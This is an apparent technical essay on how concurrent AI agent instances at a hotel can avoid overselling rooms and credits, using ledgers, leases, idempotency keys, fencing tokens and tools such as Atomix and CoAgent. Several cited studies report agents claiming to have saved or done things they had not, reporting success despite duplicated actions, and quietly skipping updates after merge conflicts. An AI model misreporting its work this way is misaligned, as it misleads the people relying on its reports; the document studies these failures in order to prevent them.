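Zhu and Wang describe a version of this with payments. Two AI workers may make one payment each. The first sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the software in charge assumes the worker has failed and returns its allowance to the budget. The second worker makes its own payment and then uses the returned allowance to make another. The first worker's payment then goes through as well, so the two have made three payments on a budget of two. A longer timeout wouldn't solve the problem because a lost request and a lost reply look the same to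 the sender.

Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps an uncertain unit out of use until there is proof of what happened. The proof can be a receipt or a statement from the receiving system that it never accepted the request and will now refuse it. Each allowance has a generation number to make that refusal possible. When the hotel reissues B's rooms, the number goes up and the booking system rejects new bookings that carry the old one, while bookings it has already accepted stand. If no proof arrives, the protocol can write the unit off. The researchers checked this design with formal models and by deliberately crashing programs, but not with live language models.

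Generation numbers protect only actions that pass through the booking system. They can't recall a message that a guest has already read, so the manager has to choose between two kinds of allowance. B can make firm promises, but then the hotel must hold B's rooms until it hears from B. Or B can offer rooms on condition that the hotel confirms the booking by 20:30. Unconfirmed offers then expire with the lease and the hotel can reuse the rooms, but guests who reach B during the outage can only request a room. In either case, B's software should check the lease when it sends a reply, because a model that starts writing at 20:29 may not finish until 20:31. The hotel should also allow a margin for differences between clocks.

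Leases work better for permissions, because the hotel has nothing to reclaim when one ends. The manager could authorise fee waivers for ten minutes at a time and keep renewing the authorisation during the rail strike. An instance then needs only a clock and the time of its last renewal to determine whether it may promise a waiver. If the manager stops renewing, all instances stop promising waivers within ten minutes, and any waivers promised before then were authorised. The drawbacks are that the manager can't stop new waivers immediately, and an instance that loses contact with the manager must stop promising them within ten minutes.

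### Giving each guest one owner

Escrow works poorly for the $100 cap. If London and Singapore could each promise a guest $50, neither could offer $80 for a broken air conditioner. But the cap applies to each guest separately, so the hotel can assign each guest's whole allowance to one copy of the ledger. For example, the London copy could handle all credits for guests staying in Europe. If a guest has two chats open, the instances in both chats send their credit requests to London. If the first has already promised $60, the second can offer at most $40, and neither request requires a message to Singapore.

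Balegas and colleagues use a similar arrangement inside each data centre, where all operations on one counter go to the same server. Their first design let any client update the counter and retry if another client had updated it first. It worked at low load, but failed updates soon piled up as more clients joined. When a server joins or fails, two servers may briefly handle the same counter. The database then accepts only the first write, so the other has to be retried and the limit is not breached.

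Single-owner routing makes the cap local to the owner, but not the room stock. Ana and Ben may have different owners, and each owner would have a record of only its own guest's booking. One copy could own all the sales for that night, but instances at the other site would then have to coordinate with it before every sale. The cap applies to a guest, the stock to a night and sole use to a meeting room. A single conversation can involve all three, so routing it by guest solves only the problem of the cap.

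The meeting room needs one owner because it can't be divided. If London owns it, then during an outage London instances can grant sole use and Singapore instances can only take requests.

Ownership fails if the hotel doesn't recognise its guests. Someone with accounts under two email addresses may have two owners and so collect $200. The owner is also a single point of failure for that guest's credits. If a guest in Europe opens a chat that reaches only the Singapore copy, the instance has to postpone the credit or risk exceeding the cap.

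### Offering more than the hotel can deliver

Allowances determine who may promise a room, but the hotel also has to decide when an offer uses up a room. Distributed AI researchers studied this question in the contract net protocol long before language models. A manager agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. An agent may bid on many tasks at once, and *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (2011) notes that the basic protocol doesn't explicitly deal with scarce resources or competition for them.

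An agent that reserves resources when it bids for a task may keep them from other tasks and then lose the award. If it waits for the award before reserving resources, it may win more tasks than it can carry out. *The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001; conference version 2002) describes this dilemma and compares an ad hoc solution, two more complex strategies and a statistical method. It found that none was best in every setting.

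The problem has returned with agents that can copy themselves cheaply. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, consider an AI buyer that needs one item and starts m negotiations at once, each of which succeeds with probability q. The expected number of deals beyond the one it needs is

mq − [1 − (1 − q)^m],

and the probability of two or more deals is

1 − (1 − q)^m − mq(1 − q)^(m−1).

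The same formulas apply to a hotel with one room left. Suppose its instances offer the room to five guests, each of whom independently accepts with probability 0.4. The room goes unsold only 8% of the time, but two or more guests accept 66% of the time, and the hotel gets an average of 1.08 acceptances it can't honor. If it offers the room to just one guest, it can't oversell, but the room stays empty 60% of the time unless the hotel has time to try someone else.

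Xu and Zhu's buyer negotiates in parallel but sends every deal through a "commitment manager", which lets at most one become binding. The model still includes a cost for surplus acceptances, because sellers may finalise a deal before the buyer can stop them. At the hotel, five instances can discuss the last room, but only one can offer it. That instance should use up the allowance as soon as it makes the offer, and get it back if the guest misses the payment deadline. The other four can say that someone else has first refusal. Giving the guest 15 minutes to pay instead of an hour would reduce the time the room sits idle.

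In a paper submitted in 1999, Sandholm and Lesser instead described "leveled commitment contracts", which let either side withdraw by paying a penalty set in advance. This makes early bidding less risky but changes what the bidder has promised. A hotel using such a contract would have to tell Ana the withdrawal penalty when it made the offer. The same applies to deliberate overbooking, where a hotel sells more rooms than it has because it expects some guests not to arrive.

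### Which promises need coordination

For each promise, the table gives the test result and the simplest arrangement that lets an instance decide without waiting for the other site.

| Promise | Can valid results always merge? | How to let an instance decide alone | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on a guest's preference | Yes | Nothing needed | None |
| Issue a booking reference | Yes, if the hotel lets each site choose the number | Give each site its own range | Numbers don't run in sequence |
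| Quote the fee under the written policy | Yes | Nothing needed, if the booking is in the local copy | None |
| Sell one of ten similar rooms | No | Divide the stock by site and transfer rights while the link works | Some rooms may stay empty in an outage |
| Sell the last room | No | Only the site that holds the last right may offer it | The other site can only take requests |
| Promise a credit under the $100 cap | No | Give each guest one owner | No credit if the guest's chat can't reach the owner |
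| Grant sole use of the meeting room | No | Give the room one owner | The other site can only take requests |
| Waive a fee with the manager's permission | No | Grant permission for ten minutes at a time | The manager can't stop waivers immediately |
| Anything not on the list | Unknown | Don't: check the ledger or ask a person | The guest waits |

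## Recording a promise before it is sent

Allowances, owners and leases protect the hotel only if its promises are recorded in the ledger. Ana's instance recorded nothing until she paid, so Ben's instance could offer him the same room. The hotel can prevent this by writing each promise to the ledger before the guest reads it.

### The write path

An instance that wants to offer Ana the room goes through four steps:

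1. The instance drafts a reply, and the surrounding software holds it back.
2. The instance turns the promise into typed fields, such as a guest number, a date and an amount.
3. The ledger checks the invariant and stores the promise in one atomic operation, so no other write can come between the check and the storing.
4. If the ledger accepts the promise, the software sends the words. If not, the instance drafts a different reply.

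Ana's offer might look like this in the ledger:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Debtor | The hotel group |
| Creditor | Ana's guest number |
| Promise | One standard room for tonight |
| Condition | Payment of $150 |
| Deadline given to Ana | 20:15 |
| Time the ledger releases the room | 20:18 |

The fields are needed because a database can't apply a 10-room limit to free text. A promise like "We'll sort something out for you" doesn't fit any of the fields, so the software should return it to the instance for a definite offer or pass the guest to a member of staff. The hotel can later use the same fields to find promises it has to correct or withdraw.

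The third step is a conditional write, a change that the database makes only if a stated condition is true at that moment. For a room, the write is "if at least one room is free, reduce the number of free rooms by one and store this offer". Once Ana's offer has taken the last room, the write for Ben's offer fails before he has seen the offer, and his instance can draft a different reply.

### Failures in the other orders

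If the instance sends Ana an offer before recording it, the ledger may reject an offer she has already read. The software may also crash between the two steps, leaving the hotel with a promise it has no record of.

Recording first can also fail, because the software may crash before it sends the offer. The ledger then holds a room for a guest who never heard about it. This is less harmful than sending a promise that was never recorded, because the room is off sale for only 15 minutes and no guest is relying on a promise missing from the ledger.

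The transactional outbox, a common technique, handles most such crashes. Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, describes a service that stores its outgoing message in an outbox, in the same transaction as the business record. A separate program, the relay, then sends the stored messages. If the transaction fails, there is no message to send, and if it commits, the relay retries until the message is sent.

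If the relay crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it sends the message again. Richardson's solution is for the receiver to track message numbers and ignore repeats. A chat window can do this but an email inbox can't, so the hotel should put the booking reference in every message to show that two identical emails concern one room. The relay also has to check the deadline. If it recovers at 20:17, it shouldn't send Ana an offer that expired at 20:15.

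### Promises without a tool call

An instance can also make a promise without calling the tool that records it in the ledger. To measure how often this happens, Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow, in five setups. One had no tools and another had only basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to create tickets for human staff. A reply failed if it promised something the agent had no means of doing, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or made a feasible promise without the necessary tool call.

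When given no tools and no explanation of what the agent could do between messages, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it declined requests it couldn't fulfil. These figures are less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, and the automatic checker flagged more failures than human readers did. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the models' favour, the open-weight rate is at least 31.5%.

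The hotel's instances have a tool for recording promises, so the setups with tools are a closer match. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details, the open-weight models made 7.6% of the relevant promises without calling the scheduler, 8.6% without writing to memory and 2.3% without creating a ticket. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate in the scheduler setup was 1.2%. Tang and colleagues conclude that every model still makes such promises, although Gemma 4 12B made none in the scheduler setup when those replies are excluded. In the memory setup, 10.4% of replies said that a preference had been saved when the model had saved nothing. A hotel instance would make the same mistake if it told Ana "I've noted that you'd like a quiet room" without writing it down.

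Tang and colleagues tested three fixes on the open-weight models. Some fixes led models to refuse requests they could have carried out, as the last column shows. Changes are in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | about 7% |
| Tell the model what it can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
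| Instruct it to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best here, though it increased needless refusals by 5.0 points in the memory setup. None of the fixes made models call the tool more reliably. Rewriting works by removing the promise, so Ana would get an honest reply but still wouldn't get a room.

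The hotel's software should therefore hold back any promise that has no matching record in the ledger. Recognising promises in free text is hard, and the detector in this experiment missed about 31% of the replies in which human readers found a promise. The checker also looked only for a tool call and did not compare its contents with the reply, so it would pass an instance that recorded a $40 guest credit but promised $80. A safer design has ordinary software write the promise sentence from the stored record. The model can write the rest of the reply, and a checker can look for any promises the model has added.

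### Recording a promise twice

Suppose Ana's instance sends its request to the ledger and gets no response. It can't tell whether the ledger stored the offer. If the instance gives up, Ana may miss the room, but if it tries again, the ledger may hold two rooms for her. If only one room was left and the first request took it, the retry can fail because no room is free, and the instance then tells Ana she is too late even though the hotel is holding a room for her.

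Checking whether a request was carried out before retrying it prevents only some duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) ran nine models through 25,930 trials on simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing, and injected faults into their requests. When a service had carried out a request but its response got lost, frontier models almost always checked first and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of trials, while weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the first request was still on its way, the frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of trials, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%.

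Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests. Consider two cases in which a request times out. In the first, the service never carries it out. In the second, the service carries it out after a delay δ. An agent that reliably finishes the job in the first case must send the request again within some time T. Let λ be the time a completed action takes to show up in a search. If

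δ > T + λ,

the agent sees exactly the same things in both cases up to the moment it retries. It therefore retries in the second case as well, and the service acts twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In trials where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait was less effective than the standard remedy.

That remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), sets out what the receiving service should do:

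| The service receives | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A new key | Carry out the request |
| A known key, after the first request has finished | Return a result consistent with the first, without acting again |
| A known key, while the first request is in progress | Report a conflict, so that the sender can try again later |
| A known key with different contents | Reject the request as an error |

The draft lists Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and other companies that already use some version of the idea. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* adds that a retry should get the original response even if the underlying data has changed since. A retry by Ana's instance would then return the confirmation that she has the room, even though no rooms are now free.

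When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of trials and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. Agents also reported success in 90% of the trials with duplicates, so the hotel can't rely on its instances to point out a double booking.

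Software should create and attach the keys, since a model may forget or alter them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. The key then doesn't need to be stored, but a retry that words the contents differently or falls into the next time block gets a new key, and two separate requests with identical contents in the same block get the same key. For the hotel, it is simpler to generate a random key when an instance first drafts a promise and keep it with the draft. Random keys are also hard to guess. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses a key could fetch another customer's stored response.

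A key identifies a request, so it doesn't help when Carla asks two instances about the same broken air conditioner. Each instance creates its own key, so the ledger treats the requests as unrelated. The hotel can add a uniqueness constraint, a database rule that allows only one guest credit for each reported fault. When the second instance tries to record a $40 credit, the database rejects it, and the software can show that instance the $80 credit already on record.

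### One booking with timings

Ana's hold on the room is a reservation that lapses unless she pays. The ledger gives each new hold on the room a higher number than the last. In this version of the evening, the instances use keys, conditional writes and numbered holds.

| Time | Event | Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20:03:00 | Ana's instance requests the last room with key K1 | Free rooms go from 1 to 0; grants hold 33 until 20:18 |
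| 20:03:05 | The response gets lost, so the software repeats the request with K1 | Returns hold 33 again |
| 20:03:08 | Ana reads that the room is hers if she pays by 20:15 | |
| 20:04:00 | Ben's instance requests a room with key K2 | Rejects the request because no room is free |
| 20:17:50 | Ana asks to pay late; her instance sees that hold 33 is still valid and requests permission to charge her | The request is stuck in the network |
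| 20:18:00 | | Hold 33 lapses; free rooms go back to 1 |
| 20:18:40 | Ben asks again, and his instance uses key K3 | Free rooms go to 0; grants hold 34 |
| 20:19:20 | Ana's delayed request arrives with the number 33 | Rejects it because the current hold is 34 |

Ben's second attempt needs a new key, because with K2 the ledger might just repeat its earlier refusal.

The hold number is a fencing token, which works like the generation numbers on leased allowances. Kleppmann (2016) gives an example with the same two numbers, in which a program holding lock number 33 pauses and its lock expires. A second program then writes with number 34, so the storage rejects the first program's write when it resumes.

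Ana's instance checked the expiry time ten seconds before the hold lapsed, but the network then delayed its request. Kleppmann points out that checking just before a write can't solve this problem, because the program can pause or the network can delay its request after the check. He cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

A fencing token works only if the system that carries out the action checks it. The ledger can do this easily because it grants the holds. But suppose a separate system issues key cards and stores the highest number it has received. It will still accept 33 until it receives 34, so the hotel should register 34 there before telling Ben he has the room.

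If Ana pays at 20:14, the software should mark hold 33 as "payment in progress", which stops it from lapsing, before charging her card. If the payment company doesn't respond, the ledger has to keep the room for her until the outcome is clear, because she may already have paid. At 20:19:20 the ledger refused permission before anyone had charged Ana, so missing the deadline lost her the room but no money.

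### Why the ledger must reject bad writes

A developer could leave the ledger as plain storage and instruct every instance to check availability before it writes. Web developers have long worked this way. acolyer (2015), in *Feral Concurrency Control*, describes how Rails, a framework for building websites, runs a list of checks in the application and updates the database if they all pass. The weakness is that the data can change between the check and the update. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) states the general requirement that a successful check must stay protected until the program has used its result.

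Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how much a separate check helps. They ran 16 kinds of operation on a real database while another program changed the data, timing its changes to fall between the check and the write. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials, both with and without the check. This shows that the check gives a hotel no protection when the data changes before the write, which is when the hotel needs it. Real changes will seldom be so badly timed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a hotel would oversell.

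When the database itself tested the safety condition as part of the write, Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials. A rule that blocked the write if the record had changed in any way since the agent read it was equally safe, but it stopped 80% of the harmless writes, while testing the facts that mattered stopped none. That test took the database 0.19 milliseconds. For the hotel, "at least one room is free" is therefore a better condition than "this record hasn't changed", which would block an offer even if a colleague had only corrected a typing error.

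The experiment also gives a reason not to let a model supply version numbers. Some instances had to state which version of the record they had read. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. In 14.7% of its trials, the wrong number happened to match the new version, and the database accepted an unsafe write. This never happened when the software kept the number itself. Larger models probably copy more carefully, but the hotel has no reason to rely on a model to copy version numbers, keys or fencing tokens.

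A ledger that rejects bad writes must also cover everyone else who sells rooms, including front-desk staff and travel websites. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, warn that a separate database can't protect stock that other systems can allocate independently. The hotel must therefore run its check in the booking system that all sellers use, or the ledger must reserve each room there before an instance offers it.

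The ledger still can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down, such as what "sole use" excludes. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their safety conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

One database transaction can't cover a task that involves several companies' systems. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails after the email is sent, the agent can cancel the hotel and car, but the customer has already read that everything is booked.

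Atomix, released in February 2026, is software that sits between agents and their tools and delays such messages. It works as follows:

1. Each transaction gets a number, called an epoch, which fixes its place in the order. Atomix records which resources the transaction reads or changes.
2. Reversible actions, such as a refundable reservation, run straight away. For an irreversible one, such as an email, Atomix stores the call and tells the agent that it is queued.
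3. When all the calls have returned, the software running the agents seals the transaction, which can't add anything after that.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
5. If another transaction has changed something this one read, Atomix discards the email, cancels the reservations and tries again with the new data. Otherwise it sends the email.

For the fourth step, Atomix keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource. The frontier on a resource reaches e only when every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the resource has finished. A transaction with epoch e can go ahead once

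frontier(r) ≥ e

for every resource r that it has read or changed.

Suppose Ana's offer has epoch 7, Ben's has epoch 8, and both concern the last room. Ben's message waits until Ana's transaction finishes. If her offer succeeds, the room's record has changed, so Atomix discards Ben's message and his instance starts again. If her offer fails, Ben's message goes out unchanged. Carla's guest credit involves different records, so it doesn't wait for either. The hotel would have to put chat replies through the same gate as emails, because a guest can rely on either. It should also keep each transaction short. If Ana's transaction stayed open while she found her card, Ben would wait for a reply until she paid or her hold lapsed.

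Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an email should not have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or a value had changed. Atomix sent none of these emails and still delivered all 500 valid ones in a parallel test. A system that relied on compensating afterwards sent 400 of the invalid emails, and one that restored the agent to a saved point and replayed its steps sent 200. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool.

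These results depend on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. The prototype also runs as a single process on one machine, so a hotel with ledgers in London and Singapore would need to build a shared store for the frontiers. An instance that hangs can delay later work on the same resource until it times out. If a transaction includes two irreversible messages to different systems, the first may go out and the second fail, and no software above those systems can prevent this.

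### Deals between organisations

When the other party is also a business with an agent, each side has its own ledger and neither can write to the other's. Eberhardt and Habiba work through a hypothetical case in which an airline needs 300 rooms for stranded passengers. One hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams each, the airline bids 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600. If the airline's agent then writes "We accept", both sides need to know which offer the message refers to, whether the agent had permission to accept that offer, and whether the money and rooms are still available.

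In their design, an acceptance contains a fingerprint calculated from the exact text of the offer, so it can't apply to an earlier or later version. The agents negotiate, but ordinary software at each organisation decides whether to make the deal binding. The airline's software checks the agent's delegated authority, which sets out what it may buy, from whom and up to what amount. It also works out the most the offer could cost, here 120 × 600 = 72,000 dirhams, and accepts only if

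money committed + money reserved + cost of this offer ≤ budget.

It then reserves the 72,000, stores the acceptance with proof of authority and puts the message in its outbox, all in a single transaction. When the acceptance arrives, the hotel's software checks it and either allocates 120 rooms and confirms, or closes the offer. The ledger can record only one of these outcomes, so the hotel can't do both.

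If the deadline passes and the airline has heard nothing, it can't tell whether the hotel has let the offer lapse or has sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived yet. The airline therefore keeps the money reserved until it receives a confirmation or a closure, however long that takes. Ana's hold can lapse on time because the hotel's own ledger determines whether she has started to pay, but the airline has to wait for a decision made in the hotel's ledger. When Eberhardt and Habiba changed a small computer model of the rules so that the money was released at the deadline, the model produced confirmed bookings with no money reserved to pay for them. They have built only the part that carries the agents' conversations, so no real company has tested the rules for money and stock.

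The airline still needs 180 rooms, and two other hotels are competing to supply them. Each hotel may see only its own deal, so the shared record can't include the rivals' offers, the airline's total budget or the number of rooms it still needs. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was 80 rooms short could raise its price. The record also can't show that the three deals belong together, so it has to be split into three, and only the airline can connect them. The deals cost 72,000, 58,000 and 52,000 dirhams, and only the airline can check, using its own ledger, that the total stays within its budget of 200,000. Eberhardt and Habiba found that the hotels would see no more than they would with ordinary signed messages, though a shared record might help the airline's own auditors reconstruct the decision later.

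Keeping the records apart doesn't stop every leak. The airline bid 560 to the first hotel because a rival hotel had offered rooms at 580, so the first hotel can infer something about its rival's price from the bid. A filter that checks which fields a message contains can't catch this, because the airline has to send a price. Eberhardt and Habiba suggest limiting how much each message may reveal, or replacing the bargaining with sealed bids under rules announced in advance.

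## Handling facts that change while an instance is reasoning

An instance may read an authorisation for a fee waiver at 17:50 and promise the waiver at 18:10, even though the manager withdrew the authorisation at 18:00. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which an attacker or an ordinary process changes something after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it.

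A ledger that checks the authorisation when it records the promise will reject the waiver. By then the instance has spent minutes reasoning from a permission that no longer exists, and it has to write a new reply while the guest waits. In a longer task, such as moving forty bookings after a burst pipe, it may lose an hour's work. The hotel can avoid some of this waste by blocking changes while an instance reasons, or by telling the instance about changes as they happen.

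### The limit on work that waits for a lock

A lock gives one holder exclusive use of a record and makes everyone else wait. If each holder keeps the lock for d seconds, n turns take at least nd seconds, because turns can't overlap. Conflicting work can therefore proceed at a rate of at most

n/(nd) = 1/d

turns a second, however many instances the hotel runs. An instance that holds the lock through three minutes of reasoning limits the hotel to 20 turns an hour. A 50-millisecond check allows 20 a second.

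The hotel sells only about six rooms an hour, but every enquiry about that night uses up one of the 20 turns, because an instance has to take the lock before it knows whether the guest will book. Queues also form well below the limit. If 15 enquiries an hour arrive at random and each holds the lock for exactly three minutes, the lock is busy 75% of the time and the average wait is 4.5 minutes, by the standard formula for such queues. With 50-millisecond holds, the average wait is about five microseconds.

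The coding company Cursor ran into this limit when it let agents claim tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. If each agent holds the lock for a fraction f of its working time, the group can't do more than 1/f agents' worth of work, so that slowdown would fit agents holding the lock for a third to a half of the time. Some agents also failed to release the lock, and others updated the file without taking it. Cursor's account of its own system lacks detailed measurements, but it gives another reason to have ordinary software manage locks.

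### Two-phase locking

A database transaction usually needs more than one lock. Under two-phase locking, it takes a shared lock on each record it reads and an exclusive lock on each record it writes, and keeps them all until it finishes. Several transactions can hold a shared lock on the same record, but if one holds an exclusive lock, no other transaction can lock that record. Two-phase locking makes the result of concurrent transactions serializable.

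An instance that reads broadly takes many shared locks and holds them while it reasons, which blocks writers and causes deadlocks. For example, Ana's and Ben's instances could both read the room count and hold shared locks on it. To sell the room, each needs an exclusive lock, which it can't get until the other releases its shared lock. The database has to choose one instance as the victim, undo its changes and restart it, but it can't undo a message the victim has already sent to a guest.

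Programmers often prevent deadlocks by making every transaction take its locks in the same fixed order. This requires knowing in advance which resources a transaction will use. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) point out in *Agentic Transaction* that agents discover resources as they work, so developers often can't list the conflicts beforehand.

Chroma, a database company, keeps the locks but does not undo a task's finished work when the task loses them. Escriva, in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes a group of agents that maintain a company wiki. When an older task needs a page that a newer one has locked, the newer task loses its locks but keeps its finished edits. It then retries and finds those edits already on the pages. This works for a wiki, where half a batch of accurate edits is still useful, but less well for the hotel, where a half-finished booking could take a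 payment without reserving a room.

### Aborting and retrying

Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction takes no locks and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When it finishes, the database checks whether any data it read has changed. If nothing has changed, the database installs the writes. Otherwise, it discards them and the transaction starts again.

Long reasoning and broad reading both make that final check more likely to fail. If changes to the records an instance has read arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one change during d minutes of reasoning is

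1 − e^(−λd),

and the instance needs e^(λd) attempts on average. Take three minutes of reasoning and a record that changes every ten minutes on average. With one such record, λd is 0.3, and 26% of attempts fail. An instance that has read 20 of them has a λd of 6, fails 99.8% of the time and needs about 400 attempts. If its promise rests on only one of those 20 records and the database checks only that one, the failure rate is 26% again.

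A database can rerun a transaction in milliseconds, but rerunning an agent means repeating its reasoning, which takes more time and compute. An agent also can't always hold its changes in a private buffer until the end. Lyu and colleagues note that an agent repairing a live computer cluster has to make a change and observe the effect before it can choose the next step.

Snapshot isolation avoids some of these failures because it aborts a transaction only when another one has written to the same record. An instance can therefore read 20 records without increasing its chance of an abort, but if it reasons for three minutes, it relies on data that is three minutes old and gets no warning if a record has changed. In Khan's tests, snapshot isolation let stale decisions through in 3 of 100 sessions of a ticket-handling task. An agent had read the first version of a ticket and passed its decision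 to a colleague without writing anything, so the database had no write to check. A hotel instance that reads a record and then answers a guest also leaves no write to check, unless the software records the answer as a promise.

### Forking and merging

Developers of coding agents often give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the copies afterwards. The agents don't have to wait for each other, but conflicts don't appear until the merge. A line-by-line merge catches two edits to the same line, but it can miss a change in one file that breaks another. Lyu and colleagues add that a model reviewing the merged code usually can't tell why each agent made its changes.

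Agents sometimes give up when they hit merge conflicts. Escriva describes eight cases in which agents abandoned an update to an early version of Chroma's wiki, which used the version-control system Git. Three gave up after repeated conflicts, four gave up because the page had changed since they read it, and only one correctly concluded that the page needed no update. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." A hotel instance that behaved this way could leave a promise out of the ledger.

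Having a model write the merged text is unreliable too. In *S-Bus*, a paper on software for agents that share text records, Khan (2026) had GPT-4o mini merge 45 pairs of conflicting edits twice each. In two-thirds of cases, the two merged versions shared less than 60% of their words. They might still mean the same thing, but a hotel couldn't assume so. Merging also took 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for rejecting one edit and having its agent try again.

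The bigger obstacle for the hotel is that if forked instances promise eleven rooms and only ten exist, merging their records can't add a room. Forking works for drafts that nobody relies on yet, such as two versions of a seating plan for the meeting room.

### CoAgent's notify-and-repair protocol

CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues released in June 2026, neither blocks an agent nor restarts it when something changes. It sends the agent a notice and lets it decide what to fix. The software sits between the agents and their tools, and works as follows:

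1. At launch, it gives each agent a rank. The final result must match what would have happened if the agents had worked one at a time in rank order.
2. When an agent reads something, it gets a value that includes any writes so far by lower-ranked agents and leaves out writes by higher-ranked ones.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If a lower-ranked agent's write arrives after a higher-ranked agent's write to the same thing, the software undoes the higher-ranked write where necessary and restores the right order. Each tool therefore has to come with a prepared way to reverse it.
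4. If a write changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the software adds a notice with the new value to that agent's context. The agent judges whether its plan still holds and redoes only the affected steps.
5. An action that nobody can reverse, such as an email or a payment, has to wait until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

Notices go only from lower ranks to higher ones because agents that all notified each other might never stop. In the researchers' example, one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x. If both sent notices, each change would make the other agent recalculate, forever. Suppose instead that the first agent ranks lower and both values start at 8. The first agent sets x to 4 and notifies the second, which may already have set y to 4. The second then corrects y to 2 and stops.

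Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result is serializable under three assumptions. First, each agent can do its own task correctly when it works alone. Second, every action goes through a registered tool that declares what it reads and writes, and agents deal with notices of changes before they act again. Third, an agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs exactly the steps that depended on it.

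The second assumption rules out free use of a command line, so CoAgent includes another agent that builds suitable tools on request. On 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, an agent with these tools solved 63, compared with 45 for an agent with only the command line. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to the guidance that a list of tools provides, so the gain is weak evidence about concurrency.

The rule about irreversible actions makes CoAgent a poor fit for the hotel's chats. The software can't undo a promise once a guest has read it, so it would have to treat each promise as irreversible. If Ana's instance ranked below Ben's, Ben would wait for his answer until Ana's whole conversation ended. The protocol fits back-office work better. An agent moving forty bookings can reverse each move until the hotel tells the guests, and a notice that one guest has cancelled would affect only one of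 the moves.

### CoAgent's results

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on the cluster conflict described earlier, in which agent B builds a trial copy (a "canary") of a faulty service just before agent A repairs the original.

| Method | Time | Version in the trial copy | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Good | The agents took turns |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | Both agents reported success |
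| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good | A deadlock formed after about 16 seconds, and B had to start again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Good | B failed the final check and discarded about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | B received a notice and changed one setting |

Under optimistic control, B had surveyed the whole cluster at the start, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. Only one of those changes mattered to B's task, but B couldn't tell which from the failed check, so it repeated everything. With CoAgent, B completed its repair 6.4 seconds after A's write, while the restart under optimistic control took about 29 seconds.

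The canary was one of ten workloads. The researchers took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, which uses a live cluster, and gave each task a second agent designed to conflict with the first. They ran every method ten times per workload and counted a run as correct if its result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

Uncoordinated agents were about 1.5 times as fast as agents taking turns, but only 13% of their runs were correct. Two-phase locking corrected most of the errors but averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run, which left it only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns. Optimistic control averaged 0.95 aborts per run, ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens, and its correctness was within 5% of taking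 turns.

The remaining errors came from the model. In five of 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered, and serializability is not guaranteed when this happens. If the manager withdrew permission for fee waivers and the hotel notified 200 instances, a 5% error rate would leave about ten still offering waivers. The tests used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, and the researchers expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes. Even so, the hotel shouldn't rely on notices alone to enforce a limit. If the ledger still checks each promise, it will reject an unauthorised offer before the guest sees it, and the instance will have to redraft.

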